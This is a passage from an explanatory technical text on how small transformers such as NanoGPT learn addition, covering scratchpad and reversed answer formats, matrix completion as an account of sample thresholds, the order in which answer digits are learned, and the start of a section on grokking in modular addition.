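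Lee and colleagues conclude that the model can use the steps when they are informative and gradually learn to disregard them when they aren't. The result also casts some doubt on the first lemma as an explanation. After false steps, the model still has to write the answer from the highest digit down without useful carries, yet it eventually does better than the plain models. Longer training and clear boundaries between examples may explain this, since the scratchpad format has both.

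*Beyond Semantics* (2025) studied a different task, training transformers from scratch on problems whose solution steps a program can verify. Models trained on irrelevant steps solved about as many problems as models trained on correct ones, and they did better on problems unlike those in training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), on grade-school mathematics, found instead that training on clean working substantially improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems. It also found that a correct answer is a poor guide to whether the working is valid. The share of correct answers with invalid working rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23, even though every solution in the training data was valid.

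These two results need not conflict, because the tasks differ and correct steps may help more on one than on the other. For addition, correct steps clearly reduce the number of examples a model needs, even if it can eventually learn without them.

Lee and colleagues showed with subtraction that the choice of steps also matters. One scratchpad subtracts column by column and corrects a negative result at the end. For 128−367, the three columns give −3, 6 and 1, and the last step computes −300+61=−239. The other scratchpad resembles the method people learn at school. It first records which number is larger. If the second number is larger, it swaps the two and puts a minus sign in front of the result.

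| Subtraction format (10,000 examples) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 80.5% |
| Reversed | 99.6% |
| Scratchpad with a repair at the end | 100.0% |
| Scratchpad with a comparison at the start | 89.9% |

In most of the second scratchpad's errors, the model misjudged which number was larger and then carried out the remaining steps correctly. Lee and colleagues take this as a reason to break a calculation into simpler steps. A comparison can depend on every digit of both numbers, as can the first digit of a plain sum.

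However, the reversed format also requires the model to determine which number is larger before it writes anything, and it still reaches 99.6%. For example, 226−598=−372 appears in the data with the answer 273−. The minus sign comes last, but the first digit is 2 only because the second number is larger. If the first number were larger, with the same units digits, the answer would start with 8. One possible reason the model learns this comparison better from reversed data is that several characters of each short answer depend on it. In the scratchpad, the comparison sign is a single character among about 300, so a mistake there adds little to the average loss.

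Writing out intermediate steps also helps little when the steps are as hard as the problem. For sines and square roots, Lee and colleagues wrote out successive approximations that involve powers or divisions, and the gain over plain examples was small. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* reports gains in long division with a new scratchpad that divides digit by digit, which is consistent with this.

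### The cost of longer examples

The detailed scratchpad needs the fewest sums of any format, but its training set has the most characters of the three formats that reach 100%. Its 1,000 examples contain about 281,000 characters, more than four times as many as 4,000 reversed sums. However, the detailed scratchpad learned faster than the other formats for the same number of characters processed in training, counting repeats.

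The scratchpad formats still require more computation after training because their answers are longer. A plain answer averages 5 characters and a reversed one 6, compared with 41 for the simplified scratchpad and 258 for the detailed one. The computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so the relative difference in computation can be larger than the difference in length.

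How examples fill the model's input can determine whether it appears to learn. Lee and colleagues pack many sums into each stretch of training text. When *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* switched from such a continuous stream to one padded problem per stretch, accuracy on addition fell from 84% to 4%, and accuracy over all operations from 40% to 1%. The number of training steps was the same, but most of each stretch was now padding, so the model learned from about 180 characters or other tokens per step instead of 1,024. A graph over training steps would make this look like a dramatic effect of the data format, when the model had simply received less than a fifth of the training.

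Scratchpads can shorten training as well as reduce the number of examples needed. For the sums of four numbers in *Shattered Compositionality*, a standard model needed about 60,000 training steps. Adding a line that splits the numbers by place value, such as 100(8+8+2+3) for the hundreds, cut this to 10,000. A version with a further aggregation stage needed 1,000.

### Longer numbers and missing lengths

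Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with numbers of up to 5, 7 and 10 digits, using the same number of examples for each combination of lengths. Models trained on the plain format needed more and more examples as the numbers got longer, but the amount needed with the other three formats stayed fairly steady, as one would expect if a model can apply the same small rule in every column.

The same pattern appeared when a model that could already add numbers of a certain length was trained to add numbers one digit longer. With reversed or scratchpad data, it needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples of the new length. With plain data it needed far more, and the number rose with the length. If the new training data contained only four-digit sums, a model trained on plain data also lost its ability to add shorter numbers, while one trained on detailed scratchpads learned the new length and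 could still add shorter numbers.

All of these models had seen examples of every length in the test. To find out whether such models learn a method that works for any length, Lee and colleagues removed every sum with a two-digit number from the balanced set, leaving 7,655 reversed-format examples with one-digit and three-digit numbers. A model trained on these could add one-digit and three-digit numbers but failed on two-digit and four-digit ones. So the failure wasn't limited to numbers longer than those in training.

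Models trained on plain sums of up to seven digits likewise failed on eight. The detailed scratchpad shows what goes wrong. Given 8465+3541, a model trained on up to three digits began by dropping a digit from each number and writing that [8,4,6] "has 3 digits". When Lee and colleagues then supplied the entire correct working, so that the model only had to copy out the result, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006.

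In a talk on this work, Lee and colleagues say that the models implement "pseudo" algorithms. The term fits the evidence, since the tampering test shows that the reversed models behave as if they add column by column, but they do so only for layouts in their training data. High accuracy on unseen sums therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned addition in general.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) confirms that models trained on reversed addition alone struggle beyond their training length. Training them simultaneously on related tasks, such as adding each column while ignoring carries, helped them with longer sums, though results differed noticeably between random seeds.

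*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a much larger extension without any change to the network or the number format. The researchers first trained a model on 2 million reversed sums of up to 16 digits. They then had it answer 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, added its answers to the training data, and repeated this with ever longer numbers. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to 100 digits. NanoGPT's failure to extend from three digits to four came from a different test, in which the training data never included the longer sums.

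## Addition as the completion of a table

Lee and colleagues explain the jump in accuracy between 1,000 and 4,000 reversed sums by comparing addition to filling in the missing entries of a table, a well-studied mathematical problem. The comparison shows how a steady increase in data can have a sudden effect. It also leads to predictions about what NanoGPT can and can't learn, several of which are wrong.

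### A table of rank 2

Arrange all possible sums in a square table, or matrix, in which the first number picks the row and the second picks the column. A training set reveals some of the entries, and the test asks for others. For the numbers 1 to 3, the table is the sum of two simpler ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&3&4\\3&4&5\\4&5&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\2&2&2\\3&3&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\1&2&3\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

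The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of columns that can be scaled and added to produce all of its columns. Both matrices on the right have rank one, because the columns of each are multiples of a single column. The addition table has rank two, and its first two columns are enough to build the rest. The third column, for example, is twice the second minus the first. The same holds at any size $n$, because the table is $N\mathbf{1}^T+\mathbf{1}N^T$, where $N$ is the column of numbers from 1 to $n$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

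Every entry is a row value plus a column value, so three corners of any rectangle in the table determine the fourth:

$$M(i,j)=M(i,k)+M(l,j)-M(l,k)$$

Suppose we know only five of the nine entries.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **Row 2** | ? | 4 | 5 |
| **Row 3** | ? | ? | 6 |

The rule gives 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 for row 2, column 1; 3 + 5 − 4 = 4 for row 1, column 3; and 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 for row 3, column 2. The entry in row 3, column 1 requires some of these results and is 5 + 3 − 4 = 4.

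If we erase the 4 in the centre, the other four entries no longer determine any of the missing ones. We could put 10 in the centre, and the rule would fill the rest of the table without a contradiction, but the result would not be the addition table. Further computation on those four entries can't help, because they are consistent with infinitely many tables.

The rectangle rule uses more than the table's rank. A solver who knew only that the table had rank two would need eight entries of a three-by-three block to work out the ninth. *Guarantees of Riemannian Optimization for Low Rank Matrix Completion* (2016) gives the minimum for an $n\times n$ matrix of rank $r$ as $(2n-r)r$ entries, which is 396 for a 100×100 matrix of rank two. The rectangle rule can fill in the table from $2n-1$ entries, or 199, if they are in the right places.

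### Why recovery comes suddenly

Király, Theran and Tomioka (2012), in *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, showed that for almost all matrices of a given rank, which missing entries are recoverable depends only on the positions of the known entries. They represent these positions as a network with a point for each row and each column, and a line joining the row and column of each known entry. Under the rectangle rule, a missing entry is recoverable exactly when a chain of lines connects its row to its column.

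When few entries are known, the network consists of many small pieces, and each new entry determines few other cells. Once the pieces are large, a single entry can join two of them and determine many cells at once. For example, if the network for a 100×100 table consists of two pieces, each with 50 rows and 50 columns, half the table is determined, and one entry linking the pieces determines the other 5,000 cells.

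The last obstacle to recovering the whole table is usually a row or column with no known entry. If $m$ entries are known at random positions, the expected number of empty rows and columns is about $2ne^{-m/n}$. This falls below one once $m$ exceeds $n\ln(2n)$, so the threshold is proportional to $n$ up to a logarithmic factor. *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2015) proves a similar result for general low-rank matrices. When the positions are random, it is very likely enough to know a number of entries per column on the order of the rank or $\log n$, whichever is larger.

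For the 10,000 two-digit sums, standard approximations for random networks give these figures for the rectangle rule:

| Known entries | Share of the table determined | Chance of recovering the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | a few percent | almost 0 |
| 200 | 64% | almost 0 |
| 400 | 96% | 3% |
| 600 | over 99% | 67% |
| 800 | nearly 100% | 95% |

Both columns change steeply, but at different numbers of entries. With 400 entries, the rule determines almost every cell but still nearly always fails to complete the table. Full recovery is an all-or-nothing score, like exact match, so its chance jumps later than the share of cells does. The share of cells still jumps, though, and that jump is a real feature of how the pieces join up.

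### The match at 1,500 examples

Lee and colleagues ran a completion algorithm on addition tables with 20, 50, 100 and 500 rows, repeating each test 100 times, and saw the expected sharp rise in success. They then compared it with NanoGPT on two-digit sums, drawing the training sums uniformly at random, without their usual balancing, to make the comparison fair. Both began to add almost perfectly once they had around 1,500 of the table's 10,000 entries.

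The agreement is striking, but 1,500 is well above what the table requires. According to the calculation above, the rectangle rule would almost always finish with 800. The difference may arise because the published pseudo-code checks only neighbouring rows and columns, so it misses many deductions that the full rule allows. (It also fills each gap by multiplying and dividing, which is correct for tables of rank one but not for addition tables. From 2, 3 and 3 it would produce 4.5 instead of 4. This doesn't affect the success rate, because the pseudo-code counts a table as solved once every cell is full.) If a more thorough algorithm would have succeeded with half the data, the match may be partly a coincidence.

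A single table size is also a weak test. If NanoGPT were completing a table, its threshold should grow at least in proportion to $n$, so three-digit sums should need at least 15,000 examples, ten times as many as two-digit sums. With the reversed format, the model was nearly perfect at about 4,000. The three-digit training set was balanced and the two-digit one wasn't, but balancing can't explain the results for longer numbers. Completing a table for ten-digit numbers would require at least 20 billion known entries, but NanoGPT learned reversed sums of that length from at most 200,000 examples.

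The comparison also can't explain the effect of the data format. A plain sum and a reversed sum reveal the same entry of the table, yet the two formats have very different thresholds for three-digit addition.

NanoGPT does not even behave as if it had a single consistent table. The addition table is symmetric, so a correct completion gives the same answer to 12+57 and 57+12. When Lee and colleagues tested a plain-format model on 9,900 such pairs, it got both sums right in 8,700 and both wrong in 164. In the rest, about a tenth of the pairs, it got only one order right.

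### Numbers and digits missing from the training data

Table completion cannot determine the value of a row that has no entries. If 357 never appears in the training data, for example, its row is empty. Lee and colleagues used this limitation to test the comparison. They randomly picked 100, 200 or 500 of the numbers up to 999, removed every sum containing any of them from the training data, and measured accuracy on sums with at least one excluded number.

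| Numbers excluded | Plain, all sums | Plain, sums with excluded numbers | Reversed, all sums | Reversed, sums with excluded numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | – | 99.9% | – |
| 100 | 93.4% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 95.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 93.5% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With 500 numbers excluded, three quarters of the table lies in an empty row or column, and the model still fills in those entries. Lee and colleagues suggest that leaving numbers out may even help slightly, as hiding parts of an image can help a vision model. But the plain results vary by two or three points between runs, so gains of about one point are not evidence that it helps.

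NanoGPT can do this because it processes numbers as digits. It receives 357 as a 3, a 5 and a 7, and in training it has received each of them in the same position in many other numbers. A completion algorithm uses 357 only as the label of a row, so shuffling all the labels would not affect its results.

Lee and colleagues then made the test harder by withholding a digit from one position. Removing every number with a 5 in the units place also empties 100 rows and 100 columns, so for table completion it has the same effect as removing 100 random numbers. NanoGPT, however, does much worse. In the 2023 version of the paper, a model trained on reversed sums correctly answered only 66% of sums with a 5 in the units place, compared with 99.9% when nothing was withheld. The 2024 version, which gives error margins, revises the 66% to 90.3% ± 6.6 points. For the plain format, accuracy was 76.7% in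 the 2023 version and 81.8% ± 7.0 points in the 2024 one.

Even the lower figures are far better than guessing, so the model must have applied something it learned about the digit 5 in the other columns, though not reliably. Lee and colleagues argue that the units digit is the worst to withhold, since the units column never receives a carry and what the model learns there transfers to the other columns. The revised figures give this little support. With the reversed format, accuracy was 91.4% when the 5 was missing from the tens and 94.5% when it was missing from the hundreds, and the margins of error are too wide to rank the three positions.

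Models can also fail where table completion succeeds easily. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) took GPT-2, a language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They left out the square block of the table where both numbers lay between 40 and 60. More than 95% of the entries remained, enough to fill the gap with the rectangle rule; for example, 50+50 is (50+10) + (10+50) − (10+10). GPT-2 got sums near the edges of the block right but failed in the middle. When they instead left out 30% of the sums at random, it scored 100%.

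Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers answer from similar cases in the training data. That would also help explain why random exclusions did so little harm to NanoGPT, since 356 or 358 usually remains in the data when 357 is missing. However, which cases count as similar depends on the format. When they trained GPT-2 with a scratchpad, triangles of failures replaced the hole in the middle, in places where one step of the working had never occurred in training. The model could add 42 and 43, but it failed on 47+48 because no training example contained the step 4+4+1 in the tens column.

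Lee and colleagues say only that matrix completion "partially explains" the jump. But it shows that a sharp sample threshold can arise without a sudden change in the learner, because what follows from the data can change abruptly as examples accumulate. A similar argument might apply to NanoGPT if the pieces that had to join were digit combinations instead of whole numbers, but that would be a different explanation, and we can't work out its threshold from the table.

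### A sudden drop while learning to complete matrices

Transformers can also learn matrix completion itself. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained BERT to fill gaps in 7×7 matrices of rank two. BERT is a type of transformer in which every position can draw on the whole input. Each training step used 256 new random matrices with about 30% of their entries hidden. The loss, which was the average squared error over all entries, plateaued for thousands of steps and then dropped sharply at around step 15,000.

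During the plateau, the model copied the visible entries and wrote roughly zero in the gaps. When Gopalani and colleagues replaced the gap symbol with the symbol for 0.44 at step 4,000, the model wrote about 0.44 there. With the original gap symbol, its squared error on hidden entries was 0.224, almost exactly the 2/9 (0.222) expected from always guessing zero. Making all attention heads weight every position equally didn't change that error, so the model was not yet combining entries.

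After the drop, the error on hidden entries was about 0.013, and the same interference with attention raised it to 0.218. Some heads now gathered entries from the same row as the gap and others from the same column, which is the information a solver needs. Squared error shrinks as a wrong prediction gets closer to the right value, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the drop.

This result does not confirm the table account, although both involve matrix completion and both show a jump. Gopalani and colleagues point out that the two settings are completely different. The addition experiments vary how many entries of one table the training set reveals. In the BERT experiment, the share of visible entries stays fixed. Each matrix has about 34 of its 49 entries visible, and determining a rank-two matrix of that size takes at least 24. In most cases the visible entries therefore already determined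 the answer at step 1, and the model needed another 15,000 steps to learn how to work it out.

A threshold in the amount of data can mean that below it, the examples do not determine the answer. Longer training then does not help unless the learner makes a further assumption, as NanoGPT does when it treats numbers as strings of digits. A drop over training time can occur even when the data is sufficient from the start.

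The properties of the data still affect when the drop comes. For 10×10 matrices, Gopalani and colleagues found that the timing changed with the rank, and that the final error grew about tenfold with each increase in rank from one to three. Model size also matters. On the 7×7 task, a six-layer model reached the drop earlier than a four-layer one, though adding layers beyond six made little difference.

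## The order in which digits are learned

The loss fell in one sudden drop in the matrix-completion experiment by Gopalani and colleagues, but it can fall in several when a small transformer learns to add four numbers. Each drop corresponds to a particular digit of the answer. The model learns the highest digit first and the units digit last, the reverse of the order taught in school. *Shattered Compositionality*, by Xingyu Zhao and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes this order and argues that it comes from statistical links between digits in the training data.

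### One error curve for each digit

Zhao and colleagues train NanoGPT to add four whole numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, as in 349+102+382+907=1740. In the reversed format, this answer becomes 0471. The training set contains a million sums out of a possible $10^{12}$, and the model has the usual 10.6 million weights. Each training step covers 512 sums, so a run of 200,000 steps goes through the training set about a hundred times.

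Guessing gives an error rate of 90% for the units, tens and hundreds digits. The thousands digit is easier to guess, because it is 1 or 2 in about 92% of sums.

With plain answers, the model learns the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, then the tens (after about 25,000 steps) and finally the units (after about 40,000). With reversed answers, it learns them in the same order but more slowly, and the errors drop sharply at four points in training. In a second reversed run, the main transitions came at around 2,000, 40,000 and 176,000 steps. This order is surprising because the units digit, which comes first in a reversed answer, depends on only four input digits and no carry, while the thousands digit can depend on all twelve.

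The model learned the digits in the same order under most changes to the set-up. The order was the same with two other arrangements of the answer digits, with sums of two numbers, and when the model always wrote its most likely digit instead of sampling. Larger versions of NanoGPT needed more steps but learned the digits in the same order, and Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, also learned them in that order. The exception was a change in how the network represents positions. With two common alternatives, the model learned the upper three digits in the usual order but hadn't learned the units digit after more than two million steps.

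The wrong answers also got closer to the right ones. In a reversed run, the errors ranged over several hundred in either direction at around step 1,000. By step 60,000 they mostly stayed within about 20, with a roughly bell-shaped spread. Zhao and colleagues compare the model to an approximation algorithm that keeps improving. Much of this improvement follows from the order in which the model learns the digits. Once the thousands and hundreds digits are right, an answer can't be off by more than 99, and random guesses for the last two digits would produce small errors more often than large ones.

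### Why one input digit may be no help

Their explanation is easiest to see with two single digits, $A$ and $B$, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Suppose $A$ is 7. The units digit of the answer is still equally likely to be any digit, because $B$ is. The same is true for every other value of $A$, so knowing $A$ alone does not help a model predict the units digit.

But $A$ does help predict the carry, which is the higher digit of the answer. A carry occurs for seven of the ten values of $B$ when $A=7$, and for none when $A=0$.

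Once the carry is known, $A$ also narrows down the units digit. If $A$ is 7 and there is no carry, $B$ must be 0, 1 or 2, so the units digit is 7, 8 or 9. If there is a carry, the units digit is between 0 and 6.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a random digit contains 3.32 bits. The example gives these values:

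| What $A$ helps predict | Mutual information with $A$ |
|---|---|
| The carry | 0.28 bits |
| The units digit | 0 bits |
| The units digit, when the carry is known | 0.42 bits |

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for four numbers. They write the first number as $a_1a_2a_3$, from hundreds to units, and the answer as $e_0e_1e_2e_3$, from thousands to units. The carry out of column $i$ is $c_{i-1}$. If the four numbers are uniformly random, then for all $i$ and $j$ from 1 to 3,

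$$I(a_i;e_0)>0,\qquad I(a_i;e_j)=0,\qquad I(a_i;e_i\mid c_{i-1})>0.$$

Each input digit helps predict the thousands digit of the answer, but no single input digit helps predict any of the lower digits. If the carry out of a column is known, though, an input digit in that column does help predict the column's answer digit.

The zeros follow from arithmetic modulo 10. The sum of the other three digits in a column is equally likely to end in any digit from 0 to 9. Adding a fixed digit or an incoming carry only shifts these ten possibilities, so they remain equally likely.

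By the same reasoning, knowing three of the four units digits doesn't help predict the units digit of the answer, so a model has to combine all four before its predictions of that digit improve. For the thousands digit, knowing even one hundreds digit helps. The sum reaches 2,000 in about 19% of cases when the first number's hundreds digit is 0, and in about 81% when it is 9. The units digit of an input number changes this chance by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the early signal comes from the highest digits.

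According to Zhao and colleagues, the model therefore learns the thousands digit first. To get the higher digits exactly right, it has to work out the carries from below, and each carry makes the digits in the next column down informative. The model needs the carry itself for this, since they calculated that the mutual information for the tens and units is zero when only the next higher answer digit is known.

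To test the account, they computed the same quantities from the model's predicted probabilities during training. Each quantity rose to its level in the data when the loss and the corresponding digit error fell. This is limited evidence for the account, because mutual information with the input is zero when a model guesses uniformly and must match the data when it predicts perfectly. It would therefore rise as the error fell, whatever had caused the digit order.

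Multiplication is a better check because one input digit can help predict the units digit of the product. Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. If that digit is even, so is the product, and if it is 5, the product ends in 0 or 5. The models learned from both ends at once, from the highest digit down and from the units digit up. The units digit was almost free of errors before many of the higher digits were. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when the answer's digits were in plain, reversed or either of two shuffled orders, and with 50-digit numbers.

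The mutual-information account fits this result well. But the units digit of a product depends on only two input digits, compared with four for their sums, so a model might learn it early simply because its rule has fewer inputs.

### Training without the top digit

Zhao and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the training answers. In the reversed format, they replaced the thousands digit of every answer with a random digit from 0 to 3 and left the other three digits correct. The model outputs the thousands digit last in this format, so the random digit is never in its input when it predicts the others. Yet the error on most of the lower digits was still around 90% after 400,000 steps.

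Random digits also add noise to the weight updates, and that noise alone might have prevented learning. In a cleaner version of the experiment, the answers stayed correct but the thousands digit was left out of the loss. After 800,000 steps, the error on all three lower digits was again near 90%.

| Change to the training | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random thousands digit | Reversed | Lower digits not learned |
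| Random hundreds digit | Reversed | Tens error stays above 20%; units not learned |
| Random tens digit | Reversed | All other digits learned |
| Random units digit | Reversed | All other digits learned |
| No loss on thousands digit | Reversed | Lower digits not learned |
| No loss on hundreds digit | Reversed | Tens and units not learned; thousands improves but keeps a substantial error |
| Random thousands digit | Plain | Lower digits not learned |
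| Random hundreds digit | Plain | Tens and units learned, about five times more slowly |

These experiments show that, in this set-up, training on the top digit makes the lower digits learnable within a reasonable number of steps. The units digits in the reversed data were correct throughout and followed the same rule as before, but the rest of the training signal had changed, and that change determined whether the skill appeared at all.

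The results don't confirm every link in the proposed chain. With a random tens digit, the model still learned the units digit, although on a simple reading of the account it should have needed the tens digit first. This is possibly because the units carry still affects the hundreds digit in roughly one sum in seven, by changing the carry out of the tens column. Training on the hundreds digit might then be enough to make the model work out the units carry. In the plain format, the model also learned the tens and units digits without a correct hundreds digit, but much more slowly (125,000 steps for the tens and 200,000 for the units).

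The design of the network must matter as well as the data, because the models with other position encodings trained on the same kind of sums and never learned the units digit. With the scratchpad that splits the numbers by place value and totals each place, the model still learned the thousands digit first but learned the other three almost together.

The zeros in the theorem depend on uniform sampling, so a more direct test would be to make small units digits much more common than large ones in the training data. The units digit of one addend would then help predict the answer's units digit. On this account, the model should learn the answer's units digit earlier, even though the rule of addition is the same.

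### The same order with two numbers

Xu, Zhao and colleagues had already seen digits in higher positions improve first in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024). They trained a six-layer transformer on 100,000 sums of two numbers, at least one of which had the full four or five digits. Early in training, the model's output fit the correct values better at the highest positions than at the lower ones.

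Their paper is not fully consistent, because it elsewhere describes the top two positions as the last the model learns. Both statements could be true if the top digits start to improve first but become reliable last. The paper does report that the fit at the higher positions stayed lower and less stable.

Xu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the model's progress on different digit positions, and concluded that it treats them largely independently. This need not conflict with the experiments on the top digit, because curves from ordinary training can't show what would happen to the lower digits without a training signal from the higher ones.

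*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), another study of sums of two numbers, supports the same conclusion. It plots a separate loss curve for each digit and describes the digits as learned "semi-independently". The loss for the highest input position starts lower than for the others and stays lower. This held across random seeds and for numbers of 10 and 15 digits.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a model learned to add two numbers of up to four digits with reversed answers. While the loss was still on a plateau, the model made progress on the top digit of the answer, which is just the final carry. The model again learned this digit first, although the reversed format puts it last.

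### Why plain answers won this time

Zhao and colleagues' models learned faster with plain answers than with reversed ones, but Lee and colleagues got better results with reversed answers, using a NanoGPT of the same size.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) helps narrow down the cause. In its experiment on adding two three-digit numbers, every training step used a new random sample of all possible sums except those held out for testing. Models still learned more efficiently from reversed answers than from plain ones.

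| | Lee and colleagues | *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* | *Shattered Compositionality* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each sum | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Training sums | 10,000 in the main comparison, balanced | New random sample at each step | 1 million, uniform |
| Layout | Dollar signs around reversed sums only | Numbers padded to a fixed length | One sum per stretch of text |
| Horizontal axis | Distinct examples | Training samples | Training steps |
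| Better format | Reversed | Reversed | Plain |

Lee and colleagues' result does not strictly contradict the later one, because a format could need fewer distinct examples but more training steps. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because reversed answers also did better when the supply of examples was practically unlimited. For the same reason, neither the small size of Lee and colleagues' training set nor their balancing of carries is enough to explain the conflict.

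The layout probably explains some of the difference, since dollar signs alone closed most of the gap between Lee and colleagues' formats at 10,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues gave each sum its own stretch of text in both formats, so their plain models always had clear boundaries between sums. But fixed-length numbers also remove most of the ambiguity about where each sum begins and ends, and reversed answers still did better with them.

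The number of addends is the most likely remaining cause. With two numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on two input digits, which have 100 combinations. With four, there are 10,000 combinations, and the model's predictions don't improve until it uses all four digits. The units digit is therefore the hardest to learn, and in the reversed format the model must write it first, with no earlier output to help.

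In the plain format, the digits already written contain information about the next one. In 349+102+382+907=1740, the hundreds digits add up to 16. The model has already written 17 before it writes the tens digit, so the carry out of the tens column must be 1. The tens digits plus any carry from the units must therefore total between 10 and 19. Knowing this range makes a single tens digit from the numbers being added useful for predicting the next digit of the answer.

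*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* treats such hints as a possible drawback. It also tests "teacherless" training, in which the model predicts the answer without seeing the earlier correct digits. This worked better than ordinary training on plain answers but slightly worse than reversing them. The researchers suspect that leading digits let a model take shortcuts instead of learning the full calculation. These shortcuts may do more harm than good with two numbers, but the model may need the hints with four.

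This explanation is still a conjecture. Testing it would require training on two, three and four numbers in both formats with everything else unchanged. Zhao and colleagues trained two-number models in both formats, but used them to check the digit order, not to compare speed. They also report no error bars across random seeds for their main results, so we don't know how much the difference in speed varies between runs.

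### What a single accuracy curve can hide

An accuracy curve that is smooth or has a single jump can hide several sharp ones. Suppose a model adding four numbers is always right on the digits it has learned and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| Digits learned | Average digit accuracy | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 32.5% | 0.1% |
| Thousands and hundreds | 55% | 1% |
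| Thousands, hundreds and tens | 77.5% | 10% |
| All four | 100% | 100% |

Average digit accuracy rises in four equal steps, which would look like one late jump under exact match, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. However, the sharp drops in Zhao and colleagues' reversed runs also appear in the error for each digit and in the training loss, so the scoring rule did not cause them.

If the model learned the digits one after another, the average accuracy across digits could look smooth even if it learned each one abruptly. In a 41-digit product, learning one more digit adds only about two percentage points to the average. With only four digits, the average would still rise in visible steps.

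The loss curve for a single digit is also an average over different kinds of sums. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* splits the sums by what each digit requires and finds that the model learns to use a carry later than it learns to add the two digits. The loss was erratic on sums in which a carry passes through several columns, such as 445+555=1000, because the model could not handle them reliably.

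Zhao and colleagues trained a model to compare two four-digit numbers and answer with "<", ">" or "=". On test pairs like those in training, it improved on close and distant numbers at the same time, so splitting the learning curve by the distance between the numbers did not reveal a sequence of jumps.

A more specific test, using pairs that differed only in the thousands digit, did reveal a setback. The error fell at first, rose between about 200 and 500 steps, then fell and did not rise again. During the rise, the model was learning to answer "=" when digits matched, and it apparently also gave that answer for pairs with three matching digits and one different digit. The same pattern appeared with two other random seeds.

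Overall accuracy can be misleading, as an experiment with a model trained to sort four numbers shows. When the numbers were drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999, the model reached perfect accuracy on similar test problems early in training. Yet it was right only about 70% of the time when the order depended on the last of four digits, and less than 10% of the time when the four numbers all had different lengths. Such cases are rare under uniform sampling, so they barely affect the overall score.

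Zhao and colleagues then changed the training data so that three-digit and four-digit numbers were equally common and more numbers shared the same leading digits. The model now learned to place the commas correctly first, which requires knowing the length of each number, and then learned to compare the digits largely in parallel. It still sometimes swapped digits between two numbers. One test used pairs such as 6589 and 6682, which have the same first and third digits, but the number with the larger second digit has the smaller fourth digit. The model mixed up digits in 6.6% of these cases, compared with 3.6% when one number had both the larger second digit and the larger fourth digit. Its overall error rate on ordinary test problems was 1.7%.

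## Modular addition and delayed generalisation

In grokking, a model succeeds on unseen problems only long after it has fitted its training set. Researchers mostly study it with modular addition, which has no digits or carries and has so few possible problems that a network can memorise a large share of them.

### Addition on a clock

Addition modulo 7 uses only the numbers from 0 to 6 and returns to 0 after 6, much as a clock returns to 1 after 12. So 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is two more than 7. The addition table has 49 entries. Experiments usually use a larger prime such as 97 or 113, which gives 9,409 or 12,769 entries. The network receives each number as a single token, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4. The network has to learn the order from the sums.

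*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers with two layers and about 400,000 weights on tables of this kind. Each run used a random share of the table for training and the rest for testing. The paper's best-known graph shows division modulo 97, with half of the pairs in the training set. The model became almost perfect on those pairs in under 1,000 steps. It made hardly any progress on the other half for 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become almost perfect on them. Its loss on these unseen pairs rose until about step 100,000 and then began to fall.

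That run is an extreme case, because Power and colleagues turned off weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the updates that reduce the loss keep increasing it. In their tests on another task, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other settings. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* measures the delay as the time a model takes to succeed on test problems divided by the time it takes to fit its training set. This ratio is about 1,000 for the division run, but below ten in some other experiments.

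The delay grows quickly as the training set shrinks. Power and colleagues measured this on a table showing the result of combining each pair of rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. If these increases compound, going from 30% to 25% would make the median time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen pairs rose closer together.

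Training time affects how much data a model appears to need. If every run stops after 100,000 steps, models with slightly too little data will not have generalised yet, so a graph of final accuracy against the number of examples will show a threshold that is partly due to the time limit.

### How the trained network adds

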